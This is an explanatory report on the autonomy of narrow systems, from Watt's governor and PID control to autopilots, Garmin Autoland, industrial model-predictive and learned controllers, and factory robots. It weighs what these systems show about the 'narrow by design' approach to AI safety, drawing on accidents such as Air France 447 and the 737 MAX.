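# How much real-world autonomy has come from narrow systems, and what that says about narrow-by-design safety

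## What narrow, general and autonomous mean

A narrow system is a machine or program that can do one task, or a family of closely related tasks, and little else. Many narrow systems work for long stretches with nobody at the controls. A driverless metro train runs from early morning until the line closes, keeping its distance from the train ahead, stopping at platforms and opening its doors. It cannot drive a bus or answer a passenger's question. A chatbot is nearly the reverse. It can discuss tax law and correct a spreadsheet formula, but it ordinarily does nothing until somebody types.

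Machines have long been able to work independently without having broad abilities. This can seem puzzling because independence and breadth mostly rise together in people. An employee who can be left alone for a week can usually cope with whatever comes up. How independent machines can become without broad abilities matters for AI safety, because some researchers propose keeping AI narrow on purpose and still getting most of its benefits.

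### Autonomy, generality and skill

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) splits artificial general intelligence (AGI) into three properties that share its initials: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system can have much of one property and little of another. For example, a Go program can play better than any person but do nothing else. Aguirre argues that only humans currently combine all three at a high level. He sees the danger in machines that would also combine them, and he wants governments to block such machines.

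Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had drawn much the same lines earlier in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), which separates performance from generality and gives autonomy its own scale. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. Its levels run from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled adult, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks at which the system reaches a given performance. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow, and the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only emerging.

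Generality and skill are both hard to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps, by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the DeepMind scheme has only two categories, narrow and general. That scheme, by Morris and colleagues, also leaves open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill that gap with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, arguing that existing tests miss part of the range. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that the link between human percentiles and skill levels still needs specifying.

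Rougher definitions are enough for comparing real machines. Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without human action, and for how long. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Skill is how well it does them, usually compared with people.

Autonomy differs from narrowness and generality because a builder can raise or lower it without changing the machine's abilities. This is the central argument of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). An agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, may be very capable and still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The paper also describes an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, which shows that high autonomy is not evidence of high ability.

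### Three senses of "narrow"

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than specialising in one function or domain. It defines narrow AI as AI that does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. "Narrow system" is a slightly wider term than "narrow AI" because it also includes thermostats and train controllers that follow fixed rules and learn nothing.

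Sources disagree about where narrow ends and general begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that type to other jobs in biology, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. Aguirre's table of examples lists AlphaFold as narrow AI. The disagreement is partly about versions of the program and partly about whether a system that can do many tasks within a single science counts as general.

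A bigger source of confusion is that people use "narrow" for three different limits.

In the definitions above, "narrow" means *limited capability*. The system lacks the means to do other jobs. For example, no sequence of inputs will make a chess program draft an email.

*Limited use*, or narrow use, is a restriction that people place on a system, which may well run on a general model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after developers adapt it to a narrower set of tasks, and it counts any system based on that model the same way.

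A system has a *limited operating domain* if its builders designed it to work only in certain places, conditions and situations. A metro train's domain is a closed track with signalling, and a robotaxi's might be one mapped city, perhaps only when there is no snow.

A shop might build a customer-service chatbot on another company's general model. The chatbot's use is narrow, since the shop wants it to handle returns and late parcels. Its capability is broad, because the underlying model can still write code or explain chemistry. Its operating domain is also fairly wide, because customers write at any hour, in many languages, about whatever has gone wrong. Someone could reasonably call this product either narrow AI or general-purpose AI, depending on whether they meant its use or its capability.

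The difference matters for safety because users can't unlock a capability that a system lacks, but they can get around limits on how a broadly capable system is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A small operating domain protects in a different way, by keeping out most rare situations, which together are numerous enough to make a machine fail even if it handles ordinary situations well.

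### Grading autonomy

The US aviation regulator's design standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out, so a function is either automated or not. The best-known scale of degrees of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At the lowest of its ten levels, a person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; at level six, it selects an action and leaves the person time to stop it. At level ten, the computer does the whole job, including deciding whether to do it and whether to inform anyone.

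Car makers use a different scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no standby driver under its set conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 removes those conditions, so the car can drive wherever a competent human driver could.

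Sheridan and Verplank classify automation by who makes a given decision, while the SAE levels classify it by who is driving, who is the fallback, and where the system can drive. A car could therefore reach Level 5 without becoming any more general. Morris and colleagues agree, and would class a Level 5 car as narrow AI in one of their top two performance bands.

The autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI* runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous "agent". The paper describes the top level as not yet reached and likely to need a general system of exceptional skill or better, yet driverless trains were running decades before it was published. The mismatch probably arises because the scale describes how people and AI work together on mental tasks, where a fully autonomous system must recognise when to consult a human. A metro train doesn't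 need that judgement, because its builders gave it a small operating domain and made it brake and wait for the control room if the signal drops out. Much of the autonomy of narrow systems probably depends on replacing judgement with a limited domain and a default action. This works best where stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

Levels describe what designers intend. To see how autonomous a machine is in practice one has to count something, and four counts are common:

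- the intervention rate, or how often a person must help or take over, per mile, hour or task
- the time the system runs unattended
- the share of the task it covers
- the scale of deployment, in machines, hours or customers

The first two are linked by simple arithmetic. If a system needs help with probability *p* on each action, and failures are independent, its chance of getting through *n* actions alone is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Aguirre's example, a 20-step task comes out right about half the time if each step is 97% reliable. Long unattended operation requires much higher reliability. A machine that takes 1,000 actions a day and fails once in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through a day without help. To manage 99 days in 100, it has to fail only about once in 100,000 actions. Shrinking the operating domain is one of the easiest ways to lower *p*, so an intervention rate means little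 without a description of where the machine was working. For example, a low rate on a dry motorway is almost no guide to the rate in a city centre at night.

Measuring the share of the task a system does has a similar problem, because the answer depends on how broadly the task is defined. A driverless train, for example, does all of the driving but very little of the work of running a railway.

### A thermostat, a train and a coding agent

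| System | Autonomy | Generality | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Runs for years; a person sets the temperature | One variable in one building | Steadier than a person working a valve by hand |
| Driverless train | Runs a full day's service; control-room staff deal with faults | One kind of train on one railway | At least that of a trained driver, on its own line |
| Coding agent | Works for minutes or hours; a person usually sets the task and checks the result | Most software work and, through the model underneath, much else | Expert on many tasks, with lapses on some easy ones |

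The thermostat is a feedback controller, a device that repeatedly measures an error and acts to reduce it. Of the three systems, it runs unattended the longest and is the least general, while the coding agent runs unattended for the shortest time and is the most general.

The coding agent's position is also changing fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, and by December 2026 agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. That measures how long the work would take a person, so it does not translate directly into how long an agent can work unsupervised. Some of an agent's autonomy also depends on its settings, since the same software may ask permission before each command or run until it has finished. Feng and colleagues grade agents by the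 user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and a user can take several of these roles with one coding agent in an afternoon.

### The narrow-by-design claim

"Narrow by design" is the strategy of building, or permitting, only AI that lacks broad capability. Its supporters argue that people can get most of what they want from AI, including long unattended operation, from systems that can each do only one kind of job. Because such systems cannot act outside that job, they argue, people can test them properly and contain their failures, so it is safer to build them instead of highly capable general agents.

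Aguirre argues that narrow systems can be useful because, for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, developers could probably define a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. On safety, he distinguishes a system's scope, its behaviour and its results. A chess program's moves may surprise everyone, but it will go on playing chess, so only its results are unpredictable. With a general model, all three can be unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text, and it acquired abilities that they had neither predicted nor intended.

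The first argument depends heavily on tasks being "discrete" and "well-defined". Much paid work does not come as tasks of this kind, and whether engineers can divide it into them is an empirical question. Narrow systems that do valuable jobs at scale with low intervention rates would support the argument, especially if their operating domains kept growing without help from general models. So would specialised systems that match general ones on the same task at a similar cost. The argument would be weaker if general models quickly automated work that decades of narrow engineering had not, or if buyers dropped good specialised tools because one general model was cheaper to run and maintain.

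Testing the safety half of the claim requires accident records. Narrow systems do cause harm, including the biased hiring decisions, car crashes and bad medical recommendations listed in the *International AI Safety Report*. These harms count only partly against the claim, which is that narrow design limits the kind of failure, not its size. A faulty train controller can kill many people, for example, but it will not write malware. Stronger evidence against the claim would be narrow systems whose failures spread well beyond their own job, or supposedly narrow products that turned out to contain a general model and did things their owners never planned.

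AI safety researchers have had little reason to collect this evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts self-driving cars out of scope because they are narrow, and the 2025 international report also excludes narrow AI. Most of the evidence therefore comes from transport regulators, control engineers and company filings.

Some of the evidence will be hard to count for or against narrow-by-design safety. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, can produce a cheap specialised system that does one job very well. This supports the case that narrow systems are useful, but it gives much less support to a strategy of not building general models, because someone had to build one first.

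## Feedback controllers and aircraft autopilots

Feedback controllers have run without human help for longer than almost any other machines, and they are about as narrow as a machine can be. An aircraft autopilot is largely a stack of them.

### From Watt's governor to PID control

In the late 1780s Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, visited the Albion Mill in London and saw a spinning pendulum controlling the gap between millstones. Boulton and Watt adapted the idea to their steam engine. The engine turns a shaft that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

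Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes the governor's faults. The engine settled at a slightly lower speed under a heavier load, so engineers of the time said the governor could moderate but not regulate. Friction in the linkage could also make the speed swing up and down without settling.

A heated room illustrates the cause of the first fault. Suppose the air outside is at 0 degrees, and the room loses 0.1 degrees per minute for every degree it is warmer than that. The target is 20 degrees, and the heater adds 0.4 degrees per minute for every degree of error, which is the target minus the actual temperature. At temperature *T*, the room gains 0.4 × (20 − *T*) degrees per minute and loses 0.1 × *T*. These balance at 16 degrees, where both are 1.6 degrees per minute. The room can't reach 20 because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off.

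A stronger response reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the heater adds 1.9 degrees per minute for each degree of error, the room settles at 19. In systems that react with a lag, strong responses also cause swings. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), raising the gain (the strength of the response) from 1 to 5 cuts the lasting error from 50% to 17% but makes the system oscillate more. At a gain of 8, the system becomes unstable.

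The usual remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two terms to the simple response:

*u* = *P* × *e* + *I* × ∫*e* d*t* + *D* × d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the controller's output, *e* is the error, and *P*, *I* and *D* are gains that an engineer sets.

The first term is proportional to the present error, as in the heater above. The integral term adds up past errors. While the room is below 20, the sum keeps growing, and the heating grows with it. The sum stops growing when the error reaches zero, and by then the integral term alone supplies the 2 degrees per minute that the room needs to stay at 20. With *I* set to 0.04, the 4-degree error falls to 1.9 after ten minutes, 0.7 after twenty and 0.1 after forty. If the temperature outside then drops to −10, the integral term rises to 3 and brings the room back to 20, although the controller has no outdoor thermometer.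 Åström and Murray prove in general that if a system with integral action settles at all, it settles with no error.

The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, so it can turn the heater down before the room overshoots. It also amplifies sensor noise, so engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 power-station units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of controllers used only the first two terms.

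PID control requires very little knowledge of the system it controls, so the same formula can hold a room's temperature or a car's speed. That lack of knowledge can also cause problems. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car on cruise control slows down on a hill so steep that even full throttle restores its speed only gradually. The integral term, a running sum of the speed error, keeps growing while the throttle is already wide open. When the car regains its target speed, the sum holds the throttle open and the car overshoots. Engineers fix this by adding a rule that stops the sum from growing once the throttle reaches its limit.

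### The first autopilots

On 18 June 1914 Lawrence Sperry, son of the gyroscope maker Elmer Sperry, flew a Curtiss flying boat past a crowd near Paris, standing with both hands in the air while a mechanic was out on the wing. *Aircrew and Automation* (1985) recounts that the aircraft stayed level and that spectators could see its ailerons, the hinged surfaces that control roll, moving by themselves. The autopilot used four gyroscopes to keep a platform steady, measured the aircraft's tilt against it, and moved the control surfaces to cancel the tilt. By the mid-1930s, according to Bissell, several airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights.

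The Sperrys worked largely by intuition. The theory came from a 1922 paper on steering ships by the Russian-born engineer Nicolas Minorsky. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) reconstructs his work. Earlier inventors had set the rudder in proportion to the heading error, which worked on small vessels but failed on large ones. Minorsky's equations showed that this happened because ships' resistance to turning grows more slowly than their inertia as they get bigger, so swings take longer to die out. Adding a term for the rate of turn damps the swings, much as a good helmsman does by easing the rudder back early.

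A steady wind would still leave the ship slightly off course, just as the heated room stayed stuck at 16 degrees. Minorsky showed that the error disappears if the controller sets how fast the rudder moves instead of setting its angle. This amounts to adding an integral term, and the result is PID control.

The US Navy tried Minorsky's equipment on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, using the simpler method of setting the rudder's angle. At first the ship swung about 2 degrees to either side of its course. After Minorsky added a term for the swing's acceleration, the rudder needed to move only 2 or 3 degrees. The Navy removed the equipment anyway. According to a Navy captain quoted by Bennett, the main reason was that personnel at sea were "strenuously opposed to automatic steering".

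Engineers gave later autopilots more abilities by adding loops around the first one. An altitude loop measures the height error and sets a target pitch, which the inner loop then holds. A navigation loop does the same with heading. An autopilot can therefore follow a route across an ocean even though each of its controllers is as narrow as a thermostat.

### Automatic landing and voting

An autopilot has almost no time to correct its errors during landing, unlike in cruise. Just before touchdown the aircraft must flare, raising its nose to slow the descent, and in fog the pilots may see the runway too late to rescue a bad approach. Britain set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit to work on the problem. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) reports that by November 1945 engineers had fitted test aircraft with radio altimeters and connections to the autopilot, and installed an instrument landing system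 on the airfield.

Airliners still land automatically with much the same equipment. Transmitters beside the runway send out two radio beams, one marking the centreline and the other a descent path of about 3 degrees. The autopilot steers to reduce the aircraft's distance from each beam. Near the ground, it times the flare using height measured by the radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface. In fog the airport must also keep vehicles and waiting aircraft away from the transmitters, because large metal objects distort the beams. Automatic landing therefore depends on the airport as well as the aircraft, and is limited to runways with this equipment.

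The autopilot must also keep working when part of it fails. With a single channel (one set of sensors, computer and actuator), any failure means the pilots must take over during the descent. Two channels can check each other, but if they disagree there is no way to tell which one is wrong, so both disconnect. With three channels, the two that agree outvote and disconnect the third, and the landing continues. If the remaining two later disagree, they also disconnect and the pilots must take over. Many later airliners get the same protection from two self-checking autopilots.

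Voting makes system failure much less likely if the channels fail independently. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. A three-channel system loses its majority only if at least two channels fail, which has a probability of about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 1 in 33 million. This calculation does not hold if a single cause, such as a software error or ice, can disable all three channels at once.

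The Hawker Siddeley Trident, a British airliner, had three autopilots that checked each other, according to TravelUpdate's *Does anyone remember the Hawker Siddeley Trident?*. On 10 June 1965, a Trident flying from Paris to Heathrow made the first automatic landing on a scheduled airline service, according to Airways' *World's first automatic landing*. A thread on a pilots' forum, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, describes this as only an automatic flare in fair weather. The same thread credits France's Caravelle with the first approval to land automatically in thick fog, in March 1967. The Caravelle had only one channel, which was acceptable partly because the aircraft was so easy to flare.

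The Trident took longer to gain approval for comparable conditions. Another thread on the forum, *Trident autoland*, dates that approval to May 1972, almost seven years after the Heathrow landing. Regulators needed evidence that the system would almost never fail, which takes far more than one good landing and requires a close analysis of faults.

### Who flies an airliner

Autopilots now fly airliners for most of their time in the air. *Planes Without Pilots* (Markoff, 2015), a *New York Times* article, reported a survey in which Boeing 777 pilots said they flew by hand for about seven minutes of a typical flight. Airbus pilots said about half that. On a seven-hour flight, seven minutes is less than 2% of the time.

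Those minutes include the take-off and, on most flights, the landing, since crews usually use automatic landing only in poor visibility or for practice. The crew also makes most of the decisions. Pilots enter the route, agree changes with air traffic controllers, choose when to lower the flaps and wheels, and decide whether to go around a storm or divert to another airport. The autopilot carries out these choices very precisely. Its low intervention rate in cruise is therefore little evidence of whether the aircraft could manage without a crew.

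Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, takes over some of these decisions. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. Garmin lists weather, fuel, terrain and runway length among the factors the system uses to choose an airport. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), the system then transmits an emergency code and spoken radio messages, flies the approach, flares, brakes and shuts down the engine. It follows a GPS approach, so it doesn't need the radio beams that airliners use, but the runway must have a published approach with vertical guidance.

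Autoland has more autonomy than an airliner's autopilot, since it chooses the destination and lowers the landing gear, but it is hardly more general. Engineers could automate the choice of airport because it reduces to a database search with a few criteria. Autoland's task is also easier than that of an airline crew, which has to deliver passengers to a particular place on time.

Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, flew the plane to an airport near Denver and landed it safely. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) initially reported that the pilot was incapacitated, based on the aircraft's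 automated radio messages.

According to the operator's statement, quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the crew left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not use only part of the system. The false radio message came from a script written for an unconscious pilot. It did no harm, but it shows how a narrow system can misdescribe a situation its designers did not have in mind.

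The landing is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one real-world activation as of October 2026. A system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of passing that single test. Two capable pilots were also watching and ready to take over, so nobody has yet seen the system rescue passengers whose pilot cannot fly. Confidence in it rests mainly on certification tests. According to ABC News, it also does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems or runs out of fuel, which are common emergencies.

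### Handing control back

Most autopilots disconnect in situations outside their domain and hand control to the pilot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is a poor use of people. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their manual skills fade without practice. They are also likely to be needed at a difficult moment, which demands more skill than usual.

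Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The integral term in the heated room does this. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermometer returns to 20 and only the heater's rising output shows that anything has changed. An operator who watches the temperature will learn of the problem only when the heater reaches its limit and the controller can no longer compensate.

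Air France flight 447 is the best-known example of a failed handover. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic while the captain took a scheduled rest. According to the French accident investigators' final report (2012), ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

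One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. Accurate airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The A330 had three airspeed probes and should have tolerated the failure of one, but ice blocked them at nearly the same time, and voting among probes cannot handle a shared failure. The investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning misled them too, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and started again when the crew lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

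Other crews flying the same family of aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control. A handover in these conditions was therefore survivable, but survival depended on pilots who might go years without practising for it.

### MCAS and the cost of a single sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

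On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS soon after take-off. The pilots raised the nose and MCAS pushed it down again more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

A report by the US House transport committee, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), shows how a minor function became so dangerous. MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and needed a second signal, from an acceleration sensor. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal and let it move the tail about four times as far. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator,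 and Boeing classed the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had probably never heard of.

### Narrowness or poor design

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether a better but equally narrow system would have prevented the accident. For MCAS, it clearly would have. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. These changes required no broader ability, and the second sensor was already on the aircraft. The deaths came from poor design and from regulators who accepted it.

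The accidents still weaken a common argument for narrow systems, that they are easy to test because they do so little. MCAS had one simple job, yet both Boeing and its regulator misjudged what would happen if its input was wrong. The risk grew when Boeing extended MCAS to more flight conditions and gave it more power, because nobody properly redid the safety analysis. Every aircraft of the type also had the same flaw. The failure stayed within the system's job of moving the tail, as advocates of narrow design would predict, but it still killed everyone on board.

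Air France 447 is harder to classify. Ordinary design and management fixes would have helped, namely better probes, a more consistent stall warning and more training. But the autopilot disconnected because it depended on reliable airspeed data and had no other way to fly. A pilot can hold a known pitch and engine power, compare the altimeter with the other instruments and work out what has failed. The autopilot lacked this breadth, and the airline relied on its crew to supply it.

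Engineers can automate parts of that reasoning too. Airbus, for example, offers a backup display that calculates a safe speed range from the wing's angle to the oncoming air. But each addition handles a fault that somebody has already identified, and the crew remains responsible for the rest. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help as a driverless train can, so it still needs pilots, even though narrow automation has taken over most of their manual work.

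## Automation in plants, transport, warehouses and trading

Most plants, trains and warehouse robots can stop when something goes wrong, which makes them much easier than aircraft to run without a person at the controls. They still need many people because the remaining work is more varied than the work the machines have taken over.

### How industrial control is layered

An oil refinery uses separate controllers to run its thousands of valves, pumps and motors. The lowest layer of control consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and feedback loops, mostly proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops. A PLC is a rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs a short program and sets its outputs, many times a second. Car makers began using PLCs around 1970 to replace cabinets of relays that electricians had to rewire whenever a production line changed. A typical PLC rule starts a conveyor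 only if the guard is closed and the next machine is free.

A control system connects these devices across the plant. It brings their readings into a control room, raises alarms, and lets a few operators change the set point (target value) of each loop. Operators can choose the set points themselves or leave many of them to model predictive control (MPC), which oil refiners began using in the 1970s.

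MPC uses a mathematical model of the plant to compare possible futures. At each step it looks for the series of inputs *u*₀, *u*₁, … that gives the lowest total cost over the next *N* steps:

minimise Σ *cost*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) for *k* = 0 to *N* − 1, where *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

Here *x* is the state of the plant and *f* is the model. The controller rejects any series of inputs that would break a limit, such as a maximum temperature. It then applies only the first input, *u*₀, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation.

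Suppose a water tank is half full and must stay between 20% and 80%. A factory draws 10% of the tank's volume an hour now but will draw 40% an hour in the third and fourth hours, and the pump can add at most 20% an hour. A feedback loop that holds the tank at 50% would only replace what the factory drew until the heavy demand began, and the level would then drop to 10%. Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for the coming demand, so it can run the pump at full rate from the start. The level reaches 70% after two hours and then falls only to 30%. If the factory draws more than expected in the first hour, the next calculation starts from the actual level, so forecast errors do not build up unnoticed.

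A controller can learn its model from the equipment it runs. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a model predictive control system for cooling a data centre that learned a simple linear model by making safe, random changes to fan speeds and water flow.

MPC depends on the accuracy of its model. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says model-based control copes badly with conditions such as rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to machinery. When sudden rain cools the equipment, for example, experienced operators often switch off the automatic control and adjust the plant themselves. Bainbridge criticised this division of work, in which operators are left with the tasks that automation can't handle.

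### The independent safety layer

Hazardous plants also have an independent safety layer, a system that can shut equipment down whatever the main controller is doing. It has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the main controller is supposed to hold a reactor at 10 bar, the safety layer might cut off the feed when its own gauge reads 15. The shutdown does not depend on why the pressure rose. Engineers usually choose valves that need power to stay in the running position. If the power is lost, a spring moves them to the safe position, so a cut cable also stops the plant.

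The extra layer is so valuable because it is independent of the main controller. Suppose the main controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the safety layer fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed. An accident then requires both failures and should happen about once in 10,000 years. As with voting autopilots, this calculation does not hold if the failures have a common cause or if nobody notices that the backup is already broken.

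At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its computer network, which connected systems that should have been separate.

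A safety layer can be far simpler than the controller it guards. Engineers can test a pressure cut-off thoroughly even if they cannot predict everything the reactor's control software will do, which makes it less risky to try new kinds of controller. The method works only if engineers can express the danger as a measurable limit and the system has a safe state to fall back on. Pressure, temperature and liquid level meet the first condition well, but harmful advice from a chatbot does not because no gauge measures it.

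### Controllers that learn

In early 2022 Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because neither PID nor model-based control had worked. The two substances being separated boiled at similar temperatures, and the weather kept disturbing the process.

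The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. It trained on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past operating records and live readings, and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. They connected it to the real valves only after these checks, and left the plant's existing safety systems in place.

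The controller ran for 840 hours, and the plant shipped the product. Yokogawa reports that staff only had to monitor it and that "basically, no human intervention was required".

The test ran for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model still worked after a maintenance shutdown had altered the plant, and that the owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. The steam used to maintain the liquid level fell by 40% compared with manual control. In a later project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated controllers manage the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports early results of 10–15% lower steam and solvent use and far fewer manual interventions.

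All these figures come from the supplier and its customers, who have not published a count of interventions. The phrase "autonomously run a chemical plant" also overstates the 35-day run, because the controller ran only one column of the site. The run is still good evidence that narrow systems can keep expanding without help from general models, since a specialised controller took over a job that decades of earlier control engineering had left to people.

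In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings for staff at Google's data centres to apply. Google reported that the system cut cooling energy by 40% in a live test. Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out, so the developers built a version that could apply the settings itself.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded combinations that it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' limits, then sent the best remaining one to the data centre. A local control system checked the instructions against its own limits before applying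 them. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI broke a limit, the plant switched back to conventional rules.

Savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. The developers had confined it to a narrower range of conditions than it could have explored, accepting smaller savings. That may partly explain why savings were lower than the 40% in 2016, but the two tests are not directly comparable.

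*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful trial of a version of the method outside Google, at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and a conventional rule-based one took turns, usually a day at a time. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand. Both tests took place in mild seasons, and the advantage shrank when the weather was hot and the equipment was near full capacity.

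The trial also shows how much work it takes to fit a narrow system to a new site. The team had to write down 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting readings, and some of these limits conflicted, leaving no permitted action. The old controller had also rarely varied its settings, so a model trained on its records often learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions without using the settings. Engineers caught this only because they knew how the equipment should respond.

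These projects are still unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that algorithms for machine-learning cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

### Simplifying the surroundings

Engineers can also make a machine more autonomous by removing things that might make it fail. Factories have done this the longest. In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot at a plant in New Jersey, where it handled hot metal castings. A conventional robot arm repeats programmed movements while conveyors and clamps put each part in the same spot. A fence keeps people out, and opening its gate stops the arm. The robot can therefore work all day without being able to recognise a person or find a part that has moved.

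Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026). China's manufacturers have about 2 million robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). People still greatly outnumber the robots. Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, or one for every 37 people, and was the most automated of the three regions compared in IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*. Workers program and repair the robots, supply them with parts, and do much of the assembly that involves soft or awkward materials.

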